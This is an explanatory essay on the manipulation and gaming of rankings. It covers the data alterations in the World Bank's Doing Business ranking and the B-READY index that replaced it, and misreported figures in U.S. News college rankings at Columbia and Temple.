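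Staff also had few written rules to appeal to. Djankov justified withholding credit from Azerbaijan by citing the "Uzbekistan Protocol", an unwritten practice of holding back reforms that looked suspect. Others on the team did not recognise it as an established rule. Employees insisted that the late change to the minority-investor method broke Bank policy, but none could produce a document that forbade it. When a ranking rests on thousands of judgements, staff need rules written before anyone senior asks for a different answer, so that they can tell a legitimate correction from a favour.

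The investigators recommended, among other things, that the team share the rankings with nobody else until the report was final. The Bank's leaders would then have learned China's rank too late to ask the team to change it. That rule would not have stopped Djankov, who ran the work on the 2020 edition from inside the department, so the investigators also proposed regular outside audits and releasing the underlying data to researchers.

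### What the Bank stood to gain

During the China episode, the Bank was asking its member governments for more capital. The negotiations ran from mid-2017 to April 2018, when members agreed to pay in another $13 billion. China was expected to play a key part in the talks and was uneasy about how the Bank would recalculate each member's share of ownership. Georgieva told the investigators that the Bank would be in "very deep trouble" if the capital campaign missed its goals. The senior director recalled that she thanked him afterwards for doing his "bit for multilateralism", which he took to mean not angering China during the talks.

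Middle- and high-income governments could also pay the Bank's experts for advice on economic policy, including the conditions that *Doing Business* measured. Saudi Arabia had bought a good deal of this advice, and in a speech there in January 2019 Djankov had predicted that it would significantly improve the country's results. Ranking first among the improvers would have proved him right and made the contracts look worth the money. Machen and colleagues suggest that these factors could have motivated him, but the evidence is circumstantial, since Djankov attributed the request to others.

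After the 2018 edition, senior managers also worked with Chinese officials on advisory projects meant to raise China's results. BusinessWorld reports that a panel of outside experts, reviewing *Doing Business* separately, also noted that the Bank had sold such services to China and Saudi Arabia. The conflict of interest went beyond fees, because the Bank wanted to show that its advice worked and could use a client's rise in its own ranking as proof. Members of the Doing Business team said colleagues on the advisory side lobbied them to credit reforms by the governments those colleagues advised. By then the Bank had stopped the team's own staff from selling advice on the indicators they scored, but several employees thought such conflicts were impossible to avoid.

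The investigators warned that this arrangement could look like a "pay-to-play scheme". They did not report any agreement to exchange a contract for a rank, and the motives they describe could exist without one. A rater is supposed to have an incentive to catch inflated scores, but the Bank had reasons to welcome higher scores for some of its most important members and customers.

### The dispute over Georgieva's role

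Machen and colleagues concluded that Georgieva had played a key role in the changes to China's data. Witnesses told them that she said at the meeting on 18 October that she was taking charge of the matter. After the senior director told her he could accept the team's solution, she emailed him on 20 October and asked him to "wrap this up". The weekend before publication she drove to the home of a Doing Business manager to collect a printed copy of the report and, by the investigators' account, thanked the manager for helping to resolve the problem. Georgieva confirmed that this was her only visit to the manager's home and said she could not remember why she had not had the report delivered to her office.

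Georgieva said she disagreed "fundamentally" with the findings about her role in a statement that the IMF (2021) published on 16 September 2021. Five days later, she gave a fuller answer in a letter to the IMF's board. Bloomberg's *Georgieva Gives IMF Board Detailed Defense on World Bank Probe* (2021) quotes her as calling the accusation "simply untrue". She wrote that she had asked the team to check every data point thoroughly and to address complaints from many members that their reforms had not improved their ranks. She said she had learned only later that the team had decided to change China's data.

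The two accounts agree that she asked staff to look at the data again and that staff changed it, but they differ on what she wanted. Her intent matters a great deal for judging her conduct, but much less for understanding how the ranking failed. Investigators found no proof that Kim had directly ordered improper changes either, and thought his aides had probably acted to produce a result they believed he wanted. A request to double-check can have the same effect as an order if staff know which answer their superiors want. Staff who re-examine only the doubtful marks that count against one country can defend each correction and still produce a biased total. In this case, though, the Bank's review found that neither the published method nor any new information justified the changes.

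The IMF's board met eight times on the matter. Kurtenbach (2021), in *IMF backs Kristalina Georgieva after report she had ranking data manipulated to please China*, quotes its conclusion that the evidence "did not conclusively demonstrate" that Georgieva played an improper role. The board expressed full confidence in her, but its conclusion leaves open whether the investigators were right. According to the U.S. Treasury's *READOUT* (2021) of a call on 11 October, Secretary Janet Yellen told Georgieva that the investigation had raised legitimate concerns but that, without further direct evidence, there was no basis for replacing her.

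According to reports cited by the Congressional Research Service, the United States and Japan at first favoured her removal, while France, Germany, Italy, the United Kingdom, China and Russia supported her. Tooze, in *An IMF-Crisis Made in America*, points out that the Bank's leadership at the time of the inquiry dated from Donald Trump's presidency, whereas the report concentrated on events under Kim, whom Barack Obama had nominated. This political background is a reason to read the investigators' inferences about motive with some care, but it does not cast doubt on the emails or on the corrections that the Bank had published nine months earlier.

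The Bank ended the ranking in September 2021, while WilmerHale was still preparing a separate report on possible misconduct by staff. According to the Bretton Woods Project's *Death of Doing Business Report greatly exaggerated as World Bank announces rebranding* (2021), that report was to go to the Bank's human resources department and not to its board. The Bank does not appear to have published it. The following June, the IMF (2022) issued a statement on a review of its own institutional safeguards. The IMF's board gave Georgieva a second five-year term in April 2024.

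## Doing Business: how governments responded and what replaced the ranking

World Bank staff altered the data for four economies, but any government could try to raise its own rank from outside the Bank. Governments made reforms that saved firms time or money, chose reforms because the index counted them, and pressured the local lawyers and accountants who answered the Bank's questionnaires. Because one reform could both help firms and earn points, the evidence rarely shows clearly whether a country was trying to help firms or raise its rank.

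### Reforms for firms and reforms for the score

The ranking coincided with many reforms. *The Power of Ranking* (Doshi, Kelley and Simmons, 2019) cites 3,057 sets of reforms since 2006 in the areas the index covered. The share of countries where an entrepreneur could start a business in about a week rose from under 5% in 2002 to nearly a quarter by 2014. These figures come from *Doing Business* itself, so they describe legal requirements and may not reflect what firms experienced.

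Whether the reforms helped firms is less clear. The Bank commissioned a review from six economists, and *Doing Business: External Panel Review* (Alfaro, Auerbach and colleagues, 2021) found the evidence limited. The Bank's website listed academic papers supporting nine of its eleven topics, but most showed only that countries with better scores also had better outcomes at one point in time. Only one examined what happened after a score changed. Studies of particular reforms have found mixed results. After Portugal made it much cheaper to set up a firm, more firms opened and employment rose. But a review of a decade of efforts to get very small businesses to register found that most led to a modest increase in registered firms at best.

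The Indian government based its reforms directly on the index. Narendra Modi, who became prime minister in 2014, promised to lift the country from 130th place to 50th, and later to 30th. About a month after he announced the effort, the department in charge published 46 proposals that followed the Bank's sub-indicators almost exactly. The government adopted many of them, and cut the time for registering a business from 27 days to one. According to Doshi and colleagues, officials generally described the changes as ways of raising India's rank, though the reforms may also have had economic benefits. The Bank collected its Indian data only in Delhi and Mumbai, according to Business Standard's *World Bank needs to restore the credibility of 'ease of doing biz'*, so reforms elsewhere did not improve India's rank. But Modi's government also ranked the Indian states on its own 98-point reform plan,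 which spread the effort beyond those two cities.

By 2015 more than 50 governments had committees that used the Bank's indicators to plan reforms. Doshi and colleagues compared these countries with the rest.

| | With a committee | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Reforms per year, 2007–2014 | 2.7 | 1.2 |
| Change in rank, 2007–2014 | up 11 places | down 13 places |
| Places gained per reform | 1.03 | 0.55 |

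Countries with committees made more reforms, and each reform raised their rank by nearly twice as much as in countries without them (last row). One would expect this if the committees chose reforms for the points they earned, but the reforms may instead have been more thorough. Doshi and colleagues also had no record of when each committee began, so some of these countries may have been rising in the ranking before they had one.

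Alfaro and colleagues report that some governments made easy, minor technical changes that might improve their rank. Others rejected sound advice from the Bank's own experts because it conflicted with the index, which rewarded deregulation. Tax was the main example, since lower rates earned higher scores. The Bank eventually gave full marks to every country where taxes took 26.1% of a firm's profit or less. Cutting the rate below that level no longer raised a country's score, but a cut from 40% to 30% still did.

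### Pressure on the people who supplied the answers

The Bank let the professionals who answered its questionnaires choose whether to be named in the report. Bank staff told Alfaro and colleagues that they believed officials in several countries had instructed contributors how to answer. The panel knew of no publicly documented case and could not establish how common the practice was, or whether all the contributors concerned had chosen to be named. This evidence is second-hand and is not enough to estimate how many ranks the practice changed.

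The data were vulnerable to government pressure because many topics had few contributors. On average, more than seven people contributed per topic in each country, but in 14% of cases only one or two answered, and in another 31% three to five did. An official who persuaded one lawyer could therefore control half of the outside evidence on a topic. The effect on the score was less predictable, because the Bank's analysts discussed the answers with contributors rather than simply averaging them. A contributor who feared retaliation might also shade an answer without being told to.

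Alfaro and colleagues recommended that the Bank keep every contributor anonymous, recruit many more, and draw them at random from a pool of qualified people. Where it could not guarantee anonymity, they thought it should collect no data. A manual the Bank had written in April 2021, after alterations by its own staff came to light, still gave governments a central part in nominating contributors.

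### Whether publishing a rank changed behaviour

The Bank began putting country data online in 2002 but did not rank every country until 2006. Doshi and colleagues used this gap to test whether the ranking itself had an effect. They followed four measures of how hard it was to start a business in up to 134 countries: the number of procedures, the days they took, their cost, and the minimum capital a founder had to pay in. All four improved more after 2006 than before. After the researchers allowed for the existing downward trend, only the number of procedures and the cost still showed a break, with initial drops of about 2% and 5% respectively. Both results were significant only at the 10% level.

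That is weak evidence for a large effect. Every country received its rank in the same year, so there was no unranked group for comparison, and anything else that changed around 2006 could have contributed. The test may also understate the effect, because the Bank had already published lists of the best and worst performers in 2005.

Governments often said they wanted a better rank to attract investors, so Doshi and colleagues ran an experiment with 150 American investment professionals. Everyone read the same figures for an unnamed emerging economy's growth, inflation, unemployment and income per person. One group also learned that the country ranked 30th in *Doing Business*, another that it ranked 130th, and a third saw no rank. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how likely they were to recommend investing there.

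Investors who saw a rank of 30 gave ratings 1.13 points higher, on average, than those who saw a rank of 130, and those who saw no rank gave ratings 0.98 points higher than the 130 group. The 0.15-point difference between a rank of 30 and no rank could easily be chance. In this experiment, a bad rank lowered ratings while a good one raised them little, if at all, so a government near the bottom had the most reason to care. Investors making real decisions have far more than four facts to go on, and Doshi and colleagues do not claim that a higher rank brings in more money.

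### Rules on paper and firms' experience

A government that shortens a legal procedure earns points even if officials work no faster. To test how closely the measured rules matched firms' experience, Mary Hallward-Driemeier and Lant Pritchett compared *Doing Business* with the Bank's Enterprise Surveys, which are based on interviews with owners and managers of a representative sample of firms. Across countries, the two measures of how long it takes to start a business had a correlation of nearly zero, according to Alfaro and colleagues' summary of the 2015 version of the study. Doshi and colleagues, who cite an earlier version, report that firms in some countries with poor ranks for construction permits got their permits faster than firms in countries with better ranks.

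Part of the gap arises because the two sources asked different questions. *Doing Business* asked experts how long a hypothetical firm would need if it obeyed every rule, and counted at least one day for each step that could not be done online. The surveys asked real firms whether they had applied for an operating licence in the past two years and, if so, how long it had taken. The hypothetical firm also varied by topic. It made ceramic flowerpots in the questions on taxes and ran a hotel in those on insolvency. Both sets of answers could be accurate, because officials may ignore a slow procedure required by law or take months over one that should be quick.

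The comparison means that a government could climb the ranking without making it easier for firms to do business and without telling the Bank anything false. It does not prove that reforms failed, because it is mainly between countries, not between conditions before and after a law changed.

### Ranks that moved without reform

Countries could also rise and fall in the ranking because the Bank changed its method, which was Romer's complaint about Chile. In the published ranking, Chile was 25th in 2006, 49th in 2010, 34th in 2014 and 55th by 2017. It fell under the socialist president Michelle Bachelet, recovered under her conservative successor Sebastián Piñera, and fell again when she returned. Sandefur and Wadhwa, in *Why the World Bank Should Ditch the "Doing Business" Rankings*, recalculated the series for the Center for Global Development, a Washington think tank, using the same indicators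 and countries throughout. Business Standard reports that, on that basis, Chile moved only between 30th and 39th. Romer, in a post titled *Doing Business*, kept only the variables available in all five editions from 2014 to 2018. He found that Chile fell 5 places, compared with 21 to 23 in the published ranks.

An outside audit by Morck and Shou (2018), *On the Integrity of the “Ease of Doing Business” Indicators*, cleared the Bank of targeting Chile. They checked the data for Chile and twelve other economies in the 2015, 2016 and 2017 editions, found no manipulation, and thought each major change of method had a sound economic reason. They also found that these changes moved many countries' scores for reasons unrelated to business conditions, and suggested that the Bank publish a second ranking based only on components that had stayed the same. The audit did not cover the next edition, in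 which staff altered China's data.

India's case was more disputed. In October 2017 the Bank announced that the country had jumped from 130th to 100th, and Modi gave a major speech about it. The Center for Global Development's *A Change in World Bank Methodology (Not Reform) Explains India’s Rise* (2018) joins the old and new methods together. When the Bank changed its credit indicators in 2014, for instance, it scored India both ways for that year, at 81.25 under the old method and 65 under the new. The researchers multiplied India's later credit scores by 81.25/65, or 1.25, so that the switch itself caused no change. After such adjustments India rose only 5 places. (They first published 7, then corrected it when a reader found an error in their code.)

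In *Wrong criticisms of Doing Business*, Shanta Devarajan, a senior director at the World Bank, replied that the Bank had improved its method deliberately, after wide consultation, and that a country's rank always depends on how others perform. He added that India was one of only three countries to make eight reforms that year. He also rebutted the suggestion that newly added countries had shifted India's rank more than the method had. The Bank had added only Somalia in the previous four years, and Somalia came last, so it did not change any other country's rank.

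In its rejoinder, the Center for Global Development accepted that India had reformed, but showed that the Bank had raised India's previous score from 55.27 to 56.05 after publishing it. With the revised data India would have started from 123rd, so 7 of the 30 places it gained came from the revision. That leaves a rise of 23 places on the Bank's figures and 5 on the think tank's, and which is right depends on which method one holds constant. The revision added 0.78 points and seven places, almost exactly what staff had added to China's result in the next edition, so in that part of the table an ordinary correction could move a country as far as a deliberate alteration.

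### The argument over the total

Critics had told the Bank for years to publish the indicators and drop the ranking. In 2013 a panel of eleven, led by the South African minister Trevor Manuel, called dropping the ranking the most important decision the Bank faced over the report, according to the news agency IPS. The panel wanted to keep *Doing Business* but show the report's scores for ten areas separately (South China Morning Post, *Panel recommends World Bank ditch ease-of-doing-business rankings*). Some governments had their own reasons to agree. China, then 91st, had pushed for an end to the ranking, The Moscow Times (2013) reported, while Russia's president had set a target of rising from 120th to 20th by 2018.

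The Bank kept the ranking because it attracted attention. Kim, then its president, said in a World Bank statement of June 2013 that rankings had been part of the report's success. A Bank staff paper from 2005, which Doshi and colleagues quote, was blunter: "once you start keeping score everyone wants to win." Outside supporters made a similar case. The Center for Global Development's *The Doing Business Rankings* (2013) argues that a politician needs a simple message to win over ministers, legislators and the press. Five years later, researchers at the same think tank were calling for the ranking to be abolished.

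In 2021 Alfaro and colleagues again recommended dropping both the total and the ranks. They objected that the weights were arbitrary and that small changes moved ranks widely, and they thought that ranking invited the interference of recent years. Justin Sandefur, one of the six, had recalculated the results for Chile and India, so not all of the panel was new to the subject. The panel's most interesting argument was that adding an indicator to a total required the Bank to decide which direction was better, and that for taxes and labour protection there was no agreed answer. After critics objected that its indicators on employing workers counted only the costs to firms, the Bank had removed them from the ranking and later from the report. The panel wanted them back, on condition that the Bank did not rank countries on them. The Bank could then report a country's minimum wage without judging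 whether it was too high.

The panel conceded that press coverage would shrink and that other organisations might calculate their own rankings. It expected the Bank and its clients to give those rankings less weight, which it considered an advantage.

The strongest support for the ranking's influence came from within the Bank. In *The Development Effectiveness of the Use of Doing Business Indicators*, the Bank's Independent Evaluation Group wrote that reform indicators, especially those that allow country rankings, have a "powerful motivational effect". But it advised against using them as explicit goals for reform projects. Alfaro and colleagues cite the group's draft, which counted 681 projects worth $15.5 billion that had used *Doing Business* as a justification, to set aims or to track progress.

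The two reviews therefore disagreed less than it seems. Both accepted that a rank could prompt a government to act. Whether those actions were useful remained an open question, and the near-zero correlation with firms' experience is a reason to doubt that they were, at least for starting a business. The Bank released the panel's findings on 20 September 2021, four days after it ended Doing Business.

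### Business Ready

The Bank began work on a replacement within months and published the first edition of Business Ready, or B-READY, in 2024. It covers ten topics, from setting up a firm to insolvency, and divides each into three pillars: the quality of regulations, the public services that help firms comply with them, and how efficiently the system works in practice. The World Bank's *General Methodology* explains that experts answer questionnaires for the first two pillars, while the Enterprise Surveys supply the data for the third. The Bank therefore adopted the panel's main suggestion, which was to make firms' own experience part of the score.

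The 2025 report, the latest edition, appeared by the end of December 2025 and covers 101 economies, twice as many as the first. It draws on surveys of 58,000 firms and 5,000 experts, according to The New Times' *Rwanda takes top spot in Africa's 2025 business rankings*. That averages about 570 firms per economy, far too many for an official to pressure individually, but only about 50 experts, compared with roughly 80 for *Doing Business*. Experts still supply the answers for two of the three pillars, so the old pressure on contributors remains possible there.

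In its 2022 concept note for the project, the Bank promised to write down its approval procedures, give the public access to the detailed data, and produce results that outsiders could reproduce. With *Doing Business*, outside researchers had to piece together the Chile and India series themselves, and the Bank never released contributors' individual answers. Open data would make an unexplained late change easier to spot, but it would not show whether a contributor had answered under pressure.

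B-READY has no official overall rank. According to eTrade for all, a trade partnership's website, the Bank averages an economy's results across the ten topics to score each pillar, and across the three pillars to score each topic. The Bank added 43 B-READY indicators to its main database, which matches the number of pillar scores (three), topic scores (ten) and underlying results (thirty), leaving none for an overall score. When the first edition appeared, Lawder's *World Bank launches new business climate survey* reported that Hungary, Estonia and Singapore each led one of the three pillars.

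Anyone can still calculate an overall score, however, by averaging a country's three pillar scores or its ten topic scores. Both methods give the same result if every topic and pillar counts equally. In January 2026 the head of the Philippine agency for cutting red tape welcomed his country's overall place of 53rd out of 101, according to The Manila Times' *Philippines ranks 53rd in World Bank's 2025 business readiness report* (2026). It is unclear who calculated that rank. A month later, Alberto (2026) quoted the finance secretary promising further improvement in *PHL to 'do more' after 53rd rank in B-Ready report*. The New Times, a Rwandan newspaper, put Rwanda first in Africa.

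Governments can also publicize the results that flatter them. AZERTAC's *Azerbaijan Tops Financial Services Category in World Bank Business Ready Assessment* (2025) celebrates a first place, with 87.2 points, on one of ten topics. None of this amounts to gaming, and an unofficial rank may never be as influential as the Bank's own was. But by the second edition, others were producing the total, as the panel had forecast. The Bank planned to complete the three-year rollout in 2026 with an edition covering more countries.

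## American college rankings: what universities reported about themselves

U.S. News & World Report, a former news magazine that now mainly publishes rankings, has ranked American colleges since 1983. The World Bank gathered its own answers for *Doing Business*, but U.S. News relied on universities to count their own classes, teachers and students. For most of the ranking's history, a university could raise its position by changing the figures it reported.

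### The formula behind the 2022 edition

U.S. News dates each edition a year ahead, so the 2022 edition appeared in September 2021. The former university president Wally Boston, in *The Latest College Rankings*, lists these weights for it:

| Group | Weight | What went into it |
|---|---|---|
| Graduation and retention | 22% | Six-year graduation rate (17.6%), first-year students who returned (4.4%) |
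| Reputation | 20% | Survey of college presidents, provosts and admissions deans |
| Faculty resources | 20% | Class size (8%), pay (7%), faculty with the highest degree in their field (3%), student-faculty ratio (1%), share of faculty who are full-time (1%) |
| Financial resources | 10% | Spending per student |
| Graduation rate performance | 8% | Actual graduation rate against the rate U.S. News predicted |
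| Student excellence | 7% | Admission test scores (5%), school class standing (2%) |
| Social mobility | 5% | Graduation of students with Pell grants, which are federal aid for poorer students |
| Graduate debt | 5% | Federal loans |
| Alumni giving | 3% | Share of graduates who donate |

The survey made up a fifth of the score. The rest came from numbers that the universities had collected themselves, as Michael Thaddeus (2022), a mathematics professor at Columbia University, points out in *An Investigation of the Facts Behind Columbia's U.S. News Ranking*. Federal law obliges universities to report some of these numbers, such as graduation rates and spending, to the Department of Education, but not class sizes. Most leading universities publish class sizes anyway in a Common Data Set, a standard form that U.S. News helps to run, and anyone can compare the form with the ranking's figures.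 Columbia was one of eight universities in the top 100 that did not publish one. Nobody audited the figures, and Thaddeus considers U.S. News's checks cursory.

### Checking Columbia's figures

Columbia rose from 18th place in 1988 to a tie for second with Harvard and MIT in the 2022 edition, a bigger rise than any other leading university had made. To find out why, Thaddeus compared what Columbia had told U.S. News with what it had published elsewhere. The last column below gives the figures Columbia released in September 2022, after reviewing its data.

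| Indicator | Columbia's claim | Thaddeus's estimate | Columbia's revised figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classes with under 20 students | 82.5% | 62.7–66.9% | 57% |
| Classes with 50 or more | 8.9% | 10.6–12.4% | |
| Full-time faculty with the highest degree in their field | 100% | At most 96% | 95.3% |
| Non-medical faculty who are full-time | 96.5% | 74.1% | None given |
| Students per faculty member | 6 | 8–11 | None given |

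Columbia claimed the highest share of small classes in the top 100. Thaddeus tested this with the university's online directory, which gives the enrolment of every class. Columbia takes the listings down after each semester, but the Internet Archive keeps copies. The guidelines count only classes with at least one undergraduate, and the directory does not show who attends, so he could not tell how many of 939 graduate-level classes to count. He calculated the share once without any of them and once with all of them, which gave the two ends of his range. Even on the absurd assumption that undergraduates took every small graduate class and no large one, the share would be only 69.1%.

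Thaddeus found 69 full-time members of Columbia College's faculty whose highest degree was a bachelor's or a non-terminal master's. Most taught languages or worked in the School of the Arts, and one was the Nobel laureate novelist Orhan Pamuk. Columbia had 1,602 full-time faculty outside medicine, so the true share with terminal degrees could not exceed (1,602 − 69) / 1,602, or about 96%. Princeton, Harvard, Yale and MIT had all reported between 91% and 94%, which lowered their scores relative to Columbia's.

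The full-time share shows the widest gap. Columbia counted 173 part-time faculty for U.S. News and 1,662 for the government. A part-timer counts as a third of a full-timer, so the two sets of figures give:

U.S. News: 1,601 / (1,601 + 173/3) = 96.5%

Government: 1,583 / (1,583 + 1,662/3) = 74.1%

U.S. News leaves out a few small groups, such as people standing in for professors on sabbatical, but Thaddeus could not see how these groups would account for nearly 1,500 people.

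The guidelines for the student-faculty ratio exclude students only if they belong to stand-alone graduate or professional programmes, such as a law school. Columbia's graduate students in engineering and in arts and sciences share a faculty with the undergraduates, so they should be counted. Including them gives 13,727 students to 1,207 full-time faculty, or about 11 to 1. Adding part-time teachers at the rate in the government data lowers the ratio to a little over 8 to 1. Columbia had reported 6 to 1 every year since 2008, apparently by counting only undergraduates. All of the top ten seem to have done the same, while many less prestigious universities followed the guidelines and looked worse as a result.

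The discrepancies were most startling in these last two indicators, but their combined weight was 2%, so Columbia can't have gained much from them. Class size mattered more, with a weight of 8%.

Spending carried even more weight, at 10%, and it is hard to say whether Columbia reported anything false about it. Columbia told the government that it had spent $3.1 billion on instruction in 2019–20, more than Harvard, Yale and Princeton combined. In its own financial statements for that year, it reported about $2.1 billion for instruction and educational administration and another $1.2 billion for patient care, a category missing from the government filing. Total spending is exactly the same in both accounts. Thaddeus infers that Columbia had reported much of its medical centre's patient care as instruction.

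That choice was valuable because U.S. News counted instruction spending in full but multiplied research spending by the share of students who were undergraduates, about a third at Columbia. Spending reported as patient care didn't count at all. Reporting $300 million as instruction instead of research would therefore have added $200 million to the spending that counted, even though the university spent no more.

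Columbia's clinical faculty handled 2.3 million patient visits in a year when they helped teach 647 medical students. That is more than 3,500 visits per student, so it is hard to see all of this care as instruction, though Columbia could argue that medical students learn by watching doctors treat patients. New York University, which also has a large medical centre, left patient care out of its instruction figure. Yale and Wake Forest appear to have reported theirs as "academic support", which also counted towards the ranking. None of the government's categories fits this spending well, so universities have an incentive to choose one that helps their rank. World Bank staff had used similar ambiguity to raise China's Doing Business score.

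Thaddeus is not neutral, since he thinks the ranking is beyond repair, and he had no access to Columbia's calculations. But he worked almost entirely from the university's own records, and every discrepancy he found was in its favour. Careless errors alone would have gone both ways. This doesn't mean that anyone lied, since rechecking only the unfavourable figures can produce the same pattern.

### What Columbia admitted

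On 30 June 2022, the day before the deadline for the next edition, Columbia's provost announced that the university would send U.S. News no data that year because the review could not be finished in time (Boyce 2022, *Provost Mary Boyce's Statement Regarding U.S. News and World Report's Undergraduate Survey*). A week later, U.S. News removed Columbia from second place because the university had not substantiated its earlier figures, the student news site Bwog reported.

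In September 2022, Columbia University admitted in *Provost Mary Boyce Announces Release of Two Common Data Sets* that it had used "outdated and/or incorrect methodologies" for class size and faculty degrees. It had overcounted classes with under 20 students and undercounted those with 20 to 29. For degrees, it had relied on its own requirements for appointing faculty, which differ from the standard definitions in some fields. In the announcement, the university did not mention the full-time faculty share, the student-faculty ratio or spending on instruction, and it did not concede that anyone had meant to mislead.

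Columbia's new class-size figure was lower than Thaddeus's estimate, though it covers a later semester and he had found that classes were growing. Their figures for degrees were nearly the same. His methods therefore proved reliable on both indicators that Columbia corrected.

Three days later U.S. News ranked Columbia 18th, according to BestColleges' *Columbia Drops to No. 18 in Latest College Ranking*. WTOP's *Key changes in how the 2022-2023 best colleges rankings were calculated* (2022) confirms that the formula's weights had not changed since the previous edition, so new weights do not explain the fall. Columbia had submitted no data, so 18th was not the rank its corrected figures would have earned, and the 16-place fall does not measure how much false data had raised its rank.

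In mid-2025 Columbia agreed to pay $9 million to settle a lawsuit by former students, subject to a judge's approval, according to Reuters' *Columbia to pay $9 million to settle lawsuit* (2025). The agreement covers some 22,000 people who were undergraduates between 2016 and 2022, and each would receive about $273 if all applied. TaxProf Blog's *Columbia settles class action lawsuit over its submission of incorrect data* (2025), which quotes *The New York Times*, adds that Columbia did not have to admit wrongdoing but said it "deeply regrets deficiencies in prior reporting".

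### A conviction at Temple University

Moshe Porat was dean of the Fox School of Business at Temple University in Philadelphia from 1996 to 2018. A jury convicted him over the school's false figures. In *United States of America v. Moshe Porat* (2023), the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld his conviction and set out the evidence from the trial.

Porat had set up a committee to study the rankings and the data the school submitted. He later abolished it and gave the job to one employee, who reported directly to him. By 2014 the two of them and a statistics professor had worked out how U.S. News calculated its business school rankings and were falsifying data to improve the school's position. They reported that every student on the online MBA had taken the GMAT, the usual admission test for business schools, when far fewer had. They also misreported offers of admission, student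 debt and undergraduate grades. For the part-time MBA, they mixed in students from other programmes to inflate average work experience.

The online MBA went from 9th in 2014 to 1st in 2015 and stayed there for four years. The part-time MBA rose from 53rd to 7th in three years.

| Students enrolled | 2014–15 | 2017–18 | 2018–19 | 2019–20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online MBA | 133 | 336 | 144 | 106 |
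| Part-time MBA | 88 | 194 | 145 | 117 |

The government estimated that the extra students brought in nearly $40 million in tuition. Some of them might have come anyway, but once the fraud became public, enrolment fell as sharply as it had risen, and former students testified that they had chosen Fox for its rank. The statistics professor had told Porat in an email that being first could add 100 to 200 students a year.

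The scheme was exposed after the editor of a business school news site noticed the 100% figure in January 2018, as Poets&Quants' *Still Free* recounts. The figure was odd for a school that openly advertised a test waiver. Other administrators at Fox knew the figure was false and reported it to U.S. News, which later re-ranked both programmes 41st. The false reporting may have begun as early as 2010, so even the 9th place in 2014 is a doubtful baseline.

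A jury convicted Porat of wire fraud and conspiracy in November 2021, and the judge sentenced him to 14 months in prison. On appeal, he argued that the students had received the education they had paid for. The Third Circuit said the jury could reasonably find that they had also paid for a highly ranked degree and its value to employers. Porat had told graduates that a diploma was like a share of stock, and had posed with students in front of a banner reading "YOUR STOCK IS SOARING". The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in June 2025. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Supreme Court won't review the fraud conviction of former dean* (2025), he still says he is innocent and blames a subordinate.

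U.S. News did not catch either problem. A professor found one and a journalist found the other. Each could do so only because the university had also published something that contradicted the form, in one case a class directory and in the other an advertisement for a test waiver.

### Raising the score with accurate figures

Columbia's graduation rates were correct, and they probably helped it more than anything it misreported. Three graduation figures made up 22.6% of the score, and all three left out students who had transferred from another college. U.S. News took this definition from the federal data. The exclusion benefited Columbia more than most colleges because transfers made up over 30% of its incoming undergraduates. Among students who entered in 2012–13, 96% of non-transfers and 85% of transfers graduated within six years. Counting both groups lowers the rate to 92%, which would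 have moved Columbia from 6th to 26th on that measure.

Columbia also gave transfer students less generous financial aid. Thaddeus suspects that the ranking encouraged this, since money spent on transfers could not improve the graduation figures, but he concedes that this is hard to prove. A university might admit many transfers for good reasons. Transfer students at the University of California graduate at higher rates than other students.

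Universities can respond to the class-size measure in a similar way. In Columbia's revised figures, 57% of classes had under 20 students and 74% had under 25, so 17% had between 20 and 24. By moving a few students out of each of these, Columbia could have truthfully reported that up to 74% of its classes had under 20 students. The students who were moved would have needed places in other classes, perhaps in lectures that were already large. Thaddeus imagines a university with 90 classes of 5 students and 10 classes of 500. It could report that 90% of its classes are small, although about 92% of the places are in the 500-student classes.

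The pay indicator counted only tenured and tenure-track professors, so a university could score well by paying a small number of them generously and leaving more of the teaching to poorly paid lecturers. Average test scores became less reliable once many colleges made admission tests optional, because applicants with low scores tend not to submit them. U.S. News reduced a college's test result by 15% if fewer than 75% of its new students had submitted scores. WTOP's *Key changes in how 2022 best colleges rankings were calculated* (2021) explains that U.S. News lowered this threshold to 50% for the 2022 edition, partly because of the pandemic. A college could then get full credit for an average that left out the lower-scoring half of its class.

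The best-known research on gaming the rankings concerns law schools, which U.S. News ranks separately. The sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder interviewed deans, admissions staff and professors for *Rankings and Reactivity* (2007). They describe schools that moved scholarship money from students who needed it to applicants with high admission test scores. The formula at the time counted only full-time first-year students' scores, so some schools steered lower-scoring applicants into part-time programmes or admitted them as second-year transfers. Some raised their reported employment rate by giving unemployed graduates temporary jobs.

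Schools could use all of these tactics without reporting a false number. Interviews can't show how common each tactic was. A dean may also sincerely believe that better-scoring students make a better school. The part-time tactic is the clearest case of gaming, because the school enrolled the same students and only classified them differently. U.S. News later began to count part-time students too.

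### Colleges that send no data

U.S. News ranks colleges even if they refuse to fill in its form. Reed College, a small liberal arts college in Oregon, has refused since 1995. Its then president, Colin Diver, described the result in *Is There Life After Rankings?*, a 2005 article in *The Atlantic*. At first U.S. News gave Reed the lowest possible value for every missing figure, and the college fell from the second quarter of the table to the bottom quarter in one year. After protests, U.S. News turned to other published sources, and Reed recovered most of the lost ground. Applications to Reed rose by 27% over those ten years.

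The penalty may not have gone away entirely. In 2019, statistics students at Reed modeled the formula using other colleges' figures and estimated that Reed should have ranked about 38th among liberal arts colleges, but U.S. News ranked it 90th. The students had an interest in the result, and Reed's appeal to unconventional applicants may have protected it from the effects of a low rank more than a less distinctive college could expect. Still, the comparison suggests that a rater can make a voluntary form nearly compulsory by penalizing missing data.

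By 2023 the rule had become milder. Kelchen (2023), in *Making Sense of Changes to the U.S. News Rankings Methodology*, explains that when colleges did not submit faculty data, U.S. News used their government filings instead. Those filings were a year older and covered a broader group of staff, including people in university hospitals who rarely teach undergraduates. Kelchen, who edits the data for a rival ranking, did not know whether this helped or hurt colleges, but was willing to bet that colleges across the country were working out whether submitting or withholding the data would give them a better score. U.S. News also discarded the reputation ratings that colleges withholding data gave to others. Columbia withdrew from the ranking that year.

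### What U.S. News changed

U.S. News defends the ranking as a service to applicants. WHDH's *MIT, Harvard in the top 5 of U.S. News 2026 Best Colleges* quotes LaMont Jones, the managing editor for education at U.S. News, calling it a "trusted and data-backed resource" and a starting point for finding a suitable college. Thaddeus argues that one total cannot suit every applicant. An engineering student who prefers the 46th university to the 47th for its smaller classes may find that the small classes are all in the arts. He would send applicants to the government's websites, which compare colleges on one measure at a time.

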